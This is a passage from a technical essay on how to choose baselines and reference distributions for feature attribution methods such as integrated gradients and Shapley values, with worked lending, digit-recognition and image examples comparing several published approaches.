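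Even the sign of the total can change. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.2, and an applicant's probability is 0.15 (−1.73 in log-odds).

| Neutral prediction | Probability of default | Log-odds | Total for an applicant at 0.15 | Total for an applicant at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies | 0.1 | −2.20 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Lender's threshold | 0.2 | −1.39 | −0.35 | +1.39 |
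| Equal probabilities | 0.5 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 |

All three totals are correct because the applicant, whose predicted default probability is 0.15, is riskier than the average borrower, safe enough to get the loan, and much more likely to repay than to default.

I. J. Good's notion of weight of evidence isn't needed to see the appeal of the label frequencies, because Bayes' rule is enough. With 1 for default and 0 for repayment, it gives

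ln [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = ln [p(1) / p(0)] + ln [p(x|1) / p(x|0)]

The left side is the log-odds after seeing the input, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before seeing it. If the baseline predicts the label frequencies and the model's probabilities are accurate, the attributions sum to the last term, which is the evidence in the applicant's features. For the applicant with a 0.5 predicted probability of default, the sum is ln 9, or about 2.20, because her features are nine times as common among people who default as among people who repay.

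Averaging over the data gives a similar reference. Chen and colleagues point out that drawing the absent features from the data, independently of the known ones, is equivalent to averaging baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data. The reference output is then the model's average output. If f is a probability and the model is well calibrated, this average equals the label frequency. The same is not true if f is the log-odds. Suppose the model gives nine borrowers in ten a default probability of 0.01 and the tenth a probability of 0.91. The average probability is 0.1, but the average log-odds are −3.90, or a probability of about 0.02.

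Using label frequencies requires choosing which population to take them from. When one label is rare, developers often train on a sample with equal numbers of each label. In that sample p(Y) is (0.5, 0.5), but among the lender's applicants it is (0.9, 0.1).

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argues for a baseline to which the model assigns equal class probabilities. Tan considers "neutral" ambiguous because an input can be uninformative for people, for the data or for the model. A black image is uninformative for people, but Tan notes that it would be a bad baseline for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan proposes using the input that maximizes the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. This definition requires only the model, and the same baseline works for every prediction.

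Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which only some of the features determine the label, so the right attributions are known. Each baseline had the same value in every feature. IG came closest to the right attributions at roughly the value where the network's predictions had the highest entropy. MNIST's handwritten digits gave a similar result, although there the attributions were compared with a vote among several explanation methods. But MNIST contains the ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so equal probabilities are nearly the same as the label frequencies, and we can't tell from this test which is better.

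The case for a baseline with equal predicted probabilities is weaker when some labels are more common than others. If few borrowers default, a calibrated model predicts 0.5 only when a borrower's features are strong evidence of default, and an explanation measured from a baseline with that prediction leaves this evidence out. Equal probabilities are still a reasonable reference for someone who wants to know why the model favours one label over another.

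The third option depends on how people use the model. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) call a prediction neutral if the decision maker's choice depends on whether the output is above or below it. If the baseline produces that neutral value, the sign of the summed attributions matches the decision, which is useful for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her. They object to baselines drawn from the data because these don't let the user set the reference output.

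They also justify their measure of neutrality with information theory. The log-odds are the difference between the Shannon information, or surprise, of the two possible outcomes, so at log-odds of 0 the model can be called uninformative. This supports a threshold of 0.5, which they used in their experiments, but not the lender's threshold of 0.2. One of their two datasets was a balanced sample of credit card clients, for which the frequency of each label, the predicted probability at log-odds of 0 and the threshold are all 0.5.

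Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, go further and hold that a baseline lies on the decision boundary by definition, because the network's output favors neither class there. They want the sign of each attribution to have a clear meaning. In a model that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, for instance, the sign should show which class a change in hippocampal volume pushes a case toward.

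With more than two classes, however, a point on a boundary needn't be neutral among all of them. A prediction of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) is on the boundary between the first two classes, but if the three labels are equally common, it is also evidence against the third. Its KL divergence from the label frequencies is then 0.216 bits.

Some researchers still use the 2017 rule that a baseline should have a near-zero score. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, defines a baseline as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero. In the lending example, a baseline with a predicted default probability of 0.001 is only 0.14 bits from the label frequencies, but one with a predicted repayment probability of 0.001 is 3.31 bits away. The rule can therefore work tolerably for a rare class and fail badly for a common one.

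Only the label frequencies satisfy p(Y|x') = p(Y) in general. The other conventions suit questions about the model's preference or the user's decision, but their baselines carry information about the label unless they happen to coincide with the label frequencies.

### Why mutual information can't judge a fixed baseline

Requiring zero mutual information between the baseline X' and the label Y of the case being explained doesn't rule out any fixed baseline. If a program compares every photograph with the same picture of a goldfinch, X' is a constant, and knowing it doesn't help anyone guess what the other photograph shows. I(X';Y) is therefore zero, even if the model assigns probability 1 to the baseline being a goldfinch.

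The same holds for a random baseline if the draw is independent of the case. Expected gradients compares a photograph of a whale with training photographs drawn at random. Each training photograph may show its own label clearly, but none reveals that the photograph being explained shows a whale. Tan counts it as an advantage that the maximum entropy baseline doesn't depend on the input. This guarantees zero mutual information with the case's label, as it would for any constant baseline.

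The divergence D(p(Y|x')‖p(Y)) doesn't have this problem, because it treats the baseline x' as an input and compares the distribution of that input's label with the marginal distribution p(Y).

Mutual information becomes useful when the baseline is made from the input. For example, someone who sees only a blurred copy X' of a photograph X can often guess the label Y. The copy can't contain more information about the label than the photograph does, because the blurring uses only the photograph and perhaps some random noise, not the label. Therefore 0 ≤ I(X';Y) ≤ I(X;Y), where the upper bound is the data processing inequality.

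We can measure such a leak with the bag of coins from earlier, where knowing which coin someone drew gives 0.311 bits about the toss. Suppose we have only a noisy copy of that information, which indicates the right coin three times out of four. The probability of heads is then 0.625 when the copy indicates the fair coin and 0.875 when it indicates the two-headed one. The average remaining entropy is 0.749 bits, compared with 0.811 without the copy, so the copy still carries 0.062 bits about the toss.

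Tan objects that the maximum distance baseline leaves the outlines of objects visible. Baselines fitted to each input can also leak information about the label, including the boundary points that Morasso and colleagues select case by case. Features that the baseline preserves, such as the yellow in a blurred image of a goldfinch, then get little or no credit in the attributions.

### Neutral for the model, informative in the data

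The criterion p(Y|x') = p(Y) is undefined for many baselines because they never occur in the data distribution. The conditional probability p(Y|x') is p(x', Y) divided by p(x'), and for such inputs both are zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) makes a related objection to uniform noise, calling it an "unseen outlier" whose explanations are no more meaningful than those from a baseline of zeros. The model still gives an estimate q(Y|x') for these inputs, so one can compute D(q(Y|x')‖p(Y)), but this divergence describes only the model's behaviour, and there is no label frequency to check that behaviour against.

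Other baselines do occur in the data, which makes them ambiguous. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline must come from the same domain as the inputs, so a value meant to stand for a missing feature may also be a valid value. In the spam filter, (0, 0) could mean that both features are missing, but it also describes an ordinary email with no link and a known sender. Anyone with enough labelled emails can check how often such emails are spam.

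A baseline can also be neutral for the model and still plainly show its class to people. Imperceptible changes like those in the microscope example from Sundararajan and colleagues could make a network assign roughly equal probability to every class, and people would still see a microscope. *Best of both worlds* (2021) includes a related option in its list of uninformative baselines, a point chosen to maximise the entropy of the network's output while staying close to the original input's activations in a hidden layer. This closeness keeps the comparison relevant to the input, but it may also preserve much of what identifies the class. Conversely, a network can make a confident prediction on a blank image, where people see no class.

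When the aim is to explain the model, q(Y|x') seems the more important of the two distributions, because the attributions sum to a difference between model outputs, which is computed without the actual labels. But a neutral output isn't enough, even if the model is accurate, because the baseline can contain evidence for different labels that cancels out.

Suppose the lender's model computes the log-odds of default as −2.20 + 2·x₁ − 2·x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and x₂ is 1 if she has a steady job. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give an output of −2.20, which matches the label frequencies. For an applicant who has missed a payment and has no steady job, the baseline (0, 0) gives an attribution of +2 to the missed payment and 0 to the lack of a job, while the baseline (1, 1) gives 0 to the missed payment and +2 to the lack of a job.

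If the model is accurate, both baselines satisfy p(Y|x') = p(Y), yet they produce opposite attributions for the same prediction. The criterion applies to the baseline as a whole, and (1, 1) meets it only because the evidence from its two features cancels out. Features can also be uninformative individually but determine the label together. A neutral prediction is therefore not enough to choose a baseline, since many inputs may share it.

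### When the baseline should point to a class

Sarpong and Commey treat the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?", which the user sometimes already knows. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier of apples, oranges and bananas. If the user asks why the model chose "apple" and not "orange", the explanation should highlight colour, because both fruits are round. If the user asks more generally why it chose "apple", roundness might well belong in the answer.

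Shih and colleagues argue that explaining the difference between the apple and orange scores doesn't work with a black baseline. The orange score will probably stay near zero all the way from the black image to the apple, so its attributions will also be near zero, leaving only the explanation for "apple". In their experiments, maps with a zero baseline hardly changed when they changed the comparison class.

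Their solution is to use the closest realistic example of the other class as the baseline. In its simplest form, the method looks for the image x' that minimises

‖x − x'‖ − log R(x') − log S(x')

where R(x') is the probability that the image is realistic and S(x') is the classifier's probability for the other class. The distance keeps irrelevant details the same. The term with R rules out images that merely trick the classifier, like the altered microscope.

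They train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. During training, they also use the classifier they want to explain, with its weights fixed, to check whether each image belongs to the requested class. For example, to explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, they use a generated image that keeps the C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and completes the lower loop. IG then attributes the prediction mainly to the strokes that differ between the two images.

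This baseline carries about as much information about the label as a baseline can. With ten equally common digits, a prediction of 6 with complete certainty is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits from the label frequencies, which is the maximum. That is an advantage here because the user asked about 6.

Shih and colleagues tested *GANMEX* on composite images, each with an object pasted onto a background scene, and treated every combination of object and scene as a class. When two classes share either the object or the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The score was the average size of the attributions in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better. With IG, the *GANMEX* baseline scored 0.747 overall and the zero baseline scored 1.591.

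All the baselines did worse when only the scene differed between the classes. The *GANMEX* baseline scored 1.027, compared with 2.440 for zero and 1.254 for the nearest training image of the other class. A score above 1 means that the shared object got more attribution per pixel than the scene, though only slightly more with *GANMEX*.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the term that keeps the baseline close to the input, a digit could change colour, even though colour was unrelated to the label in that dataset. A generator trained without the classifier produced similar-looking baselines, but its attribution maps changed little when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the maps contained little information about that particular classifier.

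The quality of the baselines depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task. The method also needs a class to compare with, and Shih and colleagues left open how to use it to explain in general why a model with many classes chose "apple".

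## How can a baseline with a neutral prediction be found?

To find a neutral baseline, one chooses a neutral output f₀, whether the label frequencies, equal probabilities or a decision threshold, and solves f(x') = f₀ for the input x'. By completeness, the attributions then sum to f(x) − f₀. The solutions form the neutral level set, {x : f(x) = f₀}, which for most models contains far too many inputs to determine a single baseline. A prediction over ten classes has only nine free probabilities, since the tenth follows from the rest, while even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values to adjust.

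As in the lender's example, a neutral baseline determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with f₀ = 0, the neutral baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (1, 1), while the neutral baseline (1, −1) gives (0, 2). Choosing a neutral baseline therefore also requires a rule for selecting among the candidates.

### Equally extreme features

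Izzo and colleagues choose a neutral baseline by treating all features alike. They begin with a single-layer network, which computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an increasing function such as the sigmoid. For a number p between 0 and 1, they set every feature with a positive weight to its p-th quantile in the data, and every feature with a negative weight to its (1 − p)-th quantile. At p = 0, each feature takes the value that lowers the output most, and at p = 1 the value that raises it most. The output changes continuously with p, so some value of p must give the neutral output, f₀. A program finds it by raising p in small steps until the output is close enough to f₀.

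For example, suppose a lender's model computes the log-odds of default as −1 + 2·debt − income, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. Setting debt to z and income to −z gives an output of −1 + 3z. The output is zero at z = 1/3, so the neutral borrower has debt at the 63rd percentile and income at the 37th. An applicant with debt of 1 and income of −1 has log-odds of 2, of which debt contributes 1.33 and income contributes 0.67.

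The rule sets each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur. If a model gives height a positive coefficient and body weight a negative one, a high p describes a tall person who weighs almost nothing. The proof also assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no entries like those in the spam filter.

Izzo and colleagues extend the method to deeper networks, although Morasso and colleagues describe it as limited to single-layer ones. The extension works backwards from the neutral output, which determines a target for each node in the last hidden layer. Those targets determine targets in the layer before, and so on back to the input. A node gets a separate target from every node it feeds into, so the number of targets multiplies with each layer. With ten nodes in each hidden layer and one output, a network with two hidden layers needs 100 baselines, and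 one with three needs 1,000.

To use them all, the researchers rewrite the network as a larger, equivalent one with a separate copy of each node for each target. A missing feature then takes a different value in each copy. The resulting baseline is neutral, but it isn't a single input that a user could look at and judge.

Izzo and colleagues replaced features with their baseline values one after another and recorded the absolute log-odds. Only the neutral baseline brought the log-odds steadily down to zero on both datasets. The final value of zero isn't a finding, because the researchers built this baseline to give a probability of 0.5. Comparing the baselines by how they rank features is fairer, and those results were mixed. When the researchers retrained networks with the top-ranked features replaced by averages, the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data, while baselines drawn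 from the training data did best on the artificial data.

### Maximum entropy

Tan replaces the search over quantiles with an optimisation that works for a network of any depth:

x' = argmax over x of H(q(Y|x))

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is largest when all the classes are equally likely. A program starts from some input, computes how H changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase H. The program only needs to run once per model.

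A baseline defined by the model's output also avoids the coding problem that Chen and colleagues found with gender. Tan considers adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the network's first layer to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but an all-zero baseline now represents a different picture and gives different attributions. The maximum entropy baseline shifts with the data, so its attributions don't change.

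Tan also argues that the baseline is consistent with the correlations between features because the trained network has learned the distribution of the data. This seems wrong for a classifier, which is trained to estimate q(Y|x), the label probabilities for a given input, and not p(x), how likely the input is. Nothing in the objective favors images that look like the training data. Many images can also reach the maximum, so the one the program returns may depend on where it started.

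The baselines discussed earlier for tables and digits had the same value in every feature. Tan also let each pixel vary and compared the results with other baselines. The test removes pixels with positive attributions and uses the entropy of the network's prediction to score how much information the network loses. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the maximum entropy baseline scored 0.321 on average, against 0.272 for zeros and 0.274 for a blurred copy. For a convolutional network, a maximum entropy baseline with one value for all pixels did best, at 0.542, against 0.531 for zeros.

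These results are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because the test replaces the removed pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline itself. Even so, Gaussian noise scored higher than the maximum entropy baseline on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, by 0.451 to 0.445. A random ranking of the pixels scored 0.322.

### Staying close to the input

A single baseline used for every prediction may have little to do with the input being explained. Morasso and colleagues instead look for a baseline for each input. Their ideal baseline is the closest point to the input that lies on the decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral, and within the distribution of the data.

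They want the baseline to be close to the input because integrated gradients follows a straight line between the two. If the boundary is curved, a line from a distant boundary point can cross it again on the way to the input, and the gradients at that crossing describe a part of the boundary that is irrelevant to this input. A line from the nearest boundary point can't cross the boundary again, because the second crossing would be a boundary point even closer to the input.

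The Informed Baseline Search algorithm handles models with two classes. It starts from an example and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the class to which the model currently gives the lower probability. The fraction of the distance it covers equals the gap between the prediction and 0.5. If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, the point moves 40% of the way to an example of class 0. If the probability of class 1 at the new point is 0.3, it moves 20% of the way to an example of class 1, and so on until the prediction is 0.5. Repeating the search gives many boundary points, and the user picks the one closest to the input.

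The search can loop when it has few examples to draw from, so an optional factor shrinks the steps over time. On two artificial datasets with two features each, the points it found lay on the boundary computed by SplineCAM, an exact method that works only in two dimensions. Morasso and colleagues also ran the search on artificial brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative. They acknowledge that all of their data was synthetic.

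Their second condition may conflict with the first. When a model separates two classes well, its decision boundary usually runs through the gap between them, where there are few or no examples. Moving between photographs also produces the same double exposures as the paths in expected gradients.

When a linear model's output is positive, using the nearest point as the baseline also has the odd effect that no feature can get a negative attribution. Take f = x₁ + x₂ again, now at the input (3, −1), where the output is 2. The nearest point with an output of 0 is (2, −2), which gives attributions of (1, 1), while the baseline (0, 0) gives (3, −1). This happens because the line from the nearest boundary point to the input runs in the direction of the gradient, which makes each feature's attribution proportional to its squared coefficient.

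Morasso and colleagues consider this a strength, and treat mixed signs as a symptom of a bad baseline. But they also wanted doctors to use an attribution's sign to see which class a feature supports, which they can't do if the sign never changes. They therefore recommend reporting the two factors of IG, the difference between input and baseline and the accumulated gradient, separately. That would recover the direction of each effect, but not evidence against the prediction, like the −1 that x₂ receives against (0, 0), because by construction, the input differs from the nearest point only in ways that favour the predicted class.

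### Unlearning the evidence

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, also want a baseline close to the input, but they take the target prediction from a damaged copy of the network. They object that fixed baselines add assumptions that don't hold for the network. For example, a network trained on data that included blurred photographs may be just as confident on a blurred baseline as on the original image.

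Their method, UNI, has three steps. The first changes the network's weights θ to make it worse at classifying this one image:

θ̂ = θ + η ∇L / ‖∇L‖

L is the training loss on the image, and its gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the other way, so this step partly undoes what the network learned about the image. The second step returns to the original weights and looks for a small change δ to the image that makes the original network predict what the damaged one predicts:

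minimise D( q(Y|x; θ̂) ‖ q(Y|x + δ; θ) )

D is the KL divergence. The program takes ten gradient steps and rescales δ to a length of 0.25 after each one. The third step runs ordinary integrated gradients from x' = x + δ to x.

The target here is whatever the network predicts after one step of unlearning. It depends on the step size η and isn't neutral in any of the senses discussed so far. Suppose the step lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90, and the baseline's prediction matches the lower value. The attributions then divide a difference of 0.09 among the pixels and leave the other 0.90 unexplained. Choi and colleagues ask only for a baseline that is less informative than the image, which this one is.

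They also describe the baseline as featureless, which is harder to accept. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change with a total length of 0.25 averages about 0.0006 per value, or a sixth of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a person would see the same photograph. This is close to the altered microscope that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. The method removes evidence that the network uses, but that evidence may not be anything a person would recognise as a feature.

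Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six image networks. They expected confidence to rise steadily along the path from the baseline to the image, and measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfectly steady rise. For ResNet-18, UNI scored 0.97 and IG 0.69. Across all six networks, UNI scored between 0.89 and 0.99. A smooth path makes the integral easier to compute because it needs fewer points. But a function rarely changes direction over a very short distance, so any baseline this close to the image with a lower confidence would probably score high.

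They also attacked the explanations with small changes to images that alter the attributions but not the predicted class. On ResNet-18, 37.3% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack with UNI, compared with 20.0% with IG. The results for a different network, Swin-T, are identical to those for ResNet-18 for every method and both measures of robustness, which looks like a copying error.

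### A path through the predictions

UNI and Informed Baseline Search each aim for a final prediction without controlling the predictions along the way. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) first sets a route through predictions instead of pixels, from the model's prediction for the image to equal probabilities for all classes. It then searches for a sequence of images whose predictions follow that route. The last image takes the place of the baseline.

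They use the Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures the distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns every distribution into a point on a sphere, because the squares of these roots sum to 1. The shortest route between two distributions is then an arc. With two classes, the sphere reduces to a quarter of a circle. The prediction (0.933, 0.067) lies at an angle of 15°, because cos² 15° = 0.933, and equal probabilities lie at 45°. Halfway between them is 30°, which corresponds to (0.75, 0.25). A straight average of the probabilities would give (0.717, 0.283).

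Martino and Tschiatschek prefer this geometry because, up to scale, it is the only one that stays the same when someone transforms the data without losing any information about the distribution. Following the arc takes several steps:

1. The program divides the arc into T stages. T is the length of the arc divided by √(2τ), rounded up, where τ limits the KL divergence between successive predictions. With 1,000 classes and a confident prediction, the length is about 3.08, so a τ of 0.01 gives 22 stages.
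2. At each stage it computes which change to the image would bring the prediction closer to the next point on the arc.
3. It adjusts that direction using the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the prediction responds to changes in each pixel, and adds penalties for rough changes and rough images.
4. It takes a step in this direction, shortened if necessary to respect limits on the change in the prediction and in the pixels.
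5. It multiplies the average gradient of the class's logit over the step by the change in each pixel, and adds the result to the running total.

Reversing the sign of the total gives the attributions. Up to numerical error, they sum to f(x) − f(x_T), where x_T is the last image.

The main weakness is that x_T may not have the intended prediction. The program takes a limited number of steps, and the limits on each step can stop it short. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge this and recommend reporting the remaining gap between the actual and intended predictions separately from the numerical error. In their experiments, a tighter limit on pixel changes usually made the sum of the attributions more accurate but left the last prediction further from uniform. Completeness holds for the image the program reached, so a perfect sum doesn't show that that image's prediction is neutral.

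The geometry singles out one route through the predictions, but many images share each prediction along it, and penalties for roughness help decide among them. Without those penalties, the changes to the image were speckled and the attributions scored worse. So the method still assumes, in a different form, that missing information looks smooth, as the blurred baseline does. Martino and Tschiatschek say that uses beyond images would need their own penalties.

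The target is easy to change. A user who prefers label frequencies to equal probabilities can put p(Y) at the end of the arc, and a user who wants to know why the model predicted one class rather than another can put the other class there. Martino and Tschiatschek mention such targeted contrasts as a possible use.

*FRInGe* was compared with ten other methods on six networks. One test measured whether the size of the attributions matches the rise in the model's confidence as pixels are added, and *FRInGe* had the best average on five of the networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. In tests that use only the ranking of pixels, a method that integrates over increasingly blurred images did better than the other existing methods, perhaps because those tests also removed pixels by blurring.

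A faster version, FRInGe-B, merges all the other classes into one. With 1,000 classes, its target is a probability of 0.001 for the predicted class and 0.999 for the rest combined. An image that the model confidently assigns to another class can meet this target. The near-zero target score from 2017 has the same drawback.

### Averaging over neutral examples

All of these methods construct inputs, and none can guarantee that the result looks like the data. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, avoids the problem by using only observed inputs. This working paper defines the neutral output as the average outcome in regression and the label frequencies in classification. It then averages IG over the part of the data distribution that lies on the neutral level set:

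A(x) = E[ IG(x', x) | f(x') = f₀ ]

IG(x', x) is the vector of attributions for x with baseline x'. The method is therefore related to expected gradients, which averages over all the data.

For continuous outputs, almost no example has a prediction of exactly f₀, so Hentschel weights each one by how close it comes. An example whose prediction differs from f₀ by rᵢ gets a weight proportional to

exp(−½ (rᵢ/τ)²)

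where τ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The weighted average prediction will usually still miss f₀ by a little, so a second step finds the smallest adjustment to the weights that removes the difference.

For example, if the predictions for three inputs differ from f₀ by −0.5, 0 and 1, and τ = 0.5, the inputs' weights are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and the weighted average difference is −0.10. The adjustment changes the weights to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, which brings the average to zero, partly by giving more weight to the input furthest from neutral.

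Hentschel demonstrates the method on a function that can be solved exactly, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2 and the average of x₂ is 0, so f₀ = 2. But the output at the mean input (0, 0) is 1, because squaring and averaging don't commute. With the mean input as the baseline, the attributions therefore sum to f(x) − 1 instead of f(x) − 2.

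With any baseline x', the attributions are

IG₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − (x'₁ − 1)²  and  IG₂ = x₂ − x'₂

Among neutral inputs, x₂ averages 0.44 and (x₁ − 1)² averages 1.56, compared with 0 and 2 across the whole population. Expected gradients compares the population with itself, so its attributions average (0, 0) over all inputs. Hentschel's method compares the population with its neutral members, so its attributions average (0.44, −0.44).

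Explaining the mean input itself shows what this means for a single prediction. The table adds another candidate that Hentschel discusses, the neutral point closest to the mean, which is about (−0.37, 0.13) here.

| Reference for the input (0, 0) | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral point closest to the mean | −0.87 | −0.13 | −1 |
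| All of the data (expected gradients) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral inputs only (Hentschel) | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

Three of the four references are neutral, at least on average, and with each of those three the output is 1 below the neutral value. Whether x₂ contributes to that difference depends on which of the three is used.

The expected gradients answer, which Hentschel calls a wrong allocation, is wrong only if the goal is to compare an input with others that the model treats as neutral. Expected gradients is the right method for showing how an input differs from a randomly chosen one, as Hentschel also says. Hentschel allows for narrower questions too, and suggests using accepted credit applications as the reference when explaining a rejected one.

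Another argument for the neutral set is that it gives more precise estimates. In this example, the variance of the attributions across randomly drawn baselines, summed over both features, is 3.83 times as large under expected gradients as under Hentschel's method. Expected gradients therefore needs nearly four times as many baselines for the same accuracy. Needing fewer baselines is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show which of the two averages is better to estimate.

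Averaging is also one way to handle evidence that cancels out. In the earlier lending example, two kinds of neutral borrower gave attributions of (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the same applicant. If three in four neutral borrowers are of the first kind, the average is (1.5, 0.5). This gives the lender one reproducible answer, but it depends on how common each kind of borrower is, so the attributions can change when the population does, even if the model stays the same.

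Hentschel applies the same idea to Shapley values in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026).

### Few real inputs are neutral for an accurate classifier

The method works best when many examples have predictions near f₀, as they often do in regression. Hentschel trained a network to predict the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, where many houses sell for close to the average. The weights were spread over the equivalent of about 122 equally weighted houses out of 1,465. Averaged over all houses, the importance of each feature was almost the same as with expected gradients (correlation 0.996). But the top feature changed for roughly 17% to 20% of houses when Hentschel switched to expected gradients or a mean baseline.

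A good classifier is different because it is rarely undecided. Hentschel also trained a network on 1,257 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and explained its predictions for 540 more. The network classified 98.1% of those 540 correctly. The neutral weights had an effective size of about 341 images. To save time, Hentschel kept only 23 images with large weights and readjusted the weights so that the weighted average of these images was neutral.

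Averaged over the test images, pixel importance had a correlation of 0.989 with expected gradients and 0.990 with a mean image, but only about 0.75 with a black image. Individual explanations differed more, and the most important pixel matched that of expected gradients in only 55% of the images and that of the mean image in 59%. The advantage in precision nearly disappeared, with a typical variance ratio of 1.08.

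The network's accuracy limits how neutral those 341 images can be. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit, was 0.062 on the test images. A prediction of 0.1 for every digit has a log loss of ln 10 = 2.30, and no image can have a log loss below zero, so the network can have made that prediction for at most 2.7% of the test images, or 14 of the 540. By the same reasoning, it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.5 or less for at most 9% of them. If the training images were similar, this was true of at most about 112 of them, so an effective size of 341 requires putting considerable weight on digits that the network recognised.

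The rule for choosing τ may be part of the reason. Hentschel suggests setting τ to a low quantile of the distances from f₀, such as the fifth percentile. An image at that distance then always gets exp(−½) ≈ 0.61 times the weight of a perfectly neutral one, even if the nearest image is far from neutral. The rule selects the most neutral images available, whether or not they are neutral enough. The 23 images Hentschel kept may well be closer to neutral than the rest, but the paper's claim of exact neutrality applies to their weighted average.

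That average can be neutral even if none of the images is. Take one image of each digit, and suppose the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the others. Hentschel measures each image's logits relative to their mean. Over these ten images, the results average to zero for every digit, as they would with equal probabilities, so the reference passes the test even though all ten predictions are confident. This may be why expected gradients, which also averages over images of every digit, gave such similar results.

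When classes are unequal, expected gradients can fail to give a neutral baseline even on average, because the mean of the log-odds differs from the log-odds of the mean probability, as in the earlier example of the lender's borrowers. If a model gives 10% of cases a probability of 0.99 and the other 90% a probability of 0.01, the mean probability is 0.108 (log-odds of −2.11), but the mean of the log-odds is −3.68. Attributions of the log-odds therefore sum to 1.57 more than they would with a neutral baseline.

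Hentschel's adjustment corrects this total. With only these two kinds of cases, it would give the confident positives 27% of the weight instead of 10%, and the average log-odds would be −2.11, as required. Each baseline in that average would still have a probability of 0.99 or 0.01.

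## What happens to label information when missing features are filled in from data?

Computing a Shapley value requires v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Most models can't run on partial input, so the missing features need values. A baseline gives each one a fixed value. The alternative is to draw values from the data many times and average the outputs, and there are two main ways to draw them.

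Write R for the features outside S. Marginal filling-in takes their values from randomly chosen records and ignores the known features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional filling-in takes them only from records that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a health model uses weight, height and body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. If we know only that the patient weighs 120 kg, marginal filling-in may combine this weight with the height and BMI of someone who weighs 60 kg, a combination no patient can have. Conditional filling-in uses only the heights and BMIs of people who weigh 120 kg.

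Both rules start at the model's average output when no features are known and end at f(x) when all of them are. For a calibrated model that outputs probabilities, that average is the label frequency p(Y), so neither rule needs a single input with a neutral prediction.

This works only if each draw takes all the missing features from a single record. Sundararajan and Najmi show why with the model f = x₁·x₂ and two bits that always match, both equal to 1 half the time. The model's average output on the data is 0.5. If a program draws each bit from a separate record, both are 1 only a quarter of the time, and the average falls to 0.25.

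The rules usually differ when some but not all features are known. Suppose the model is exactly right, so that f(x) = p(Y=1|x). Averaging this over the records that match x_S gives p(Y=1|x_S), the frequency of the label among those records. Under conditional filling-in, v(S) is therefore the best possible prediction from the known features alone, and adding features one by one moves it from p(Y) to p(Y|x). *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that no other rule turns the best classifier for all the features into the best classifier for every subset. Marginal filling-in does so when the features are independent because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the two rules then coincide.

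### A copied feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example in which the rules give different results. X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ always equals X₁, and the model is f = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features.

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
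|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for X₂ differs. Marginal filling-in replaces X₁ with a random bit, so the output averages 0.5. Conditional filling-in uses only records with X₂ = 1, and X₁ is 1 in all of them.

Under marginal filling-in, X₁ gets ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 when averaged over the two orders, and X₂ gets 0. Under conditional filling-in, the first feature added raises the output by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

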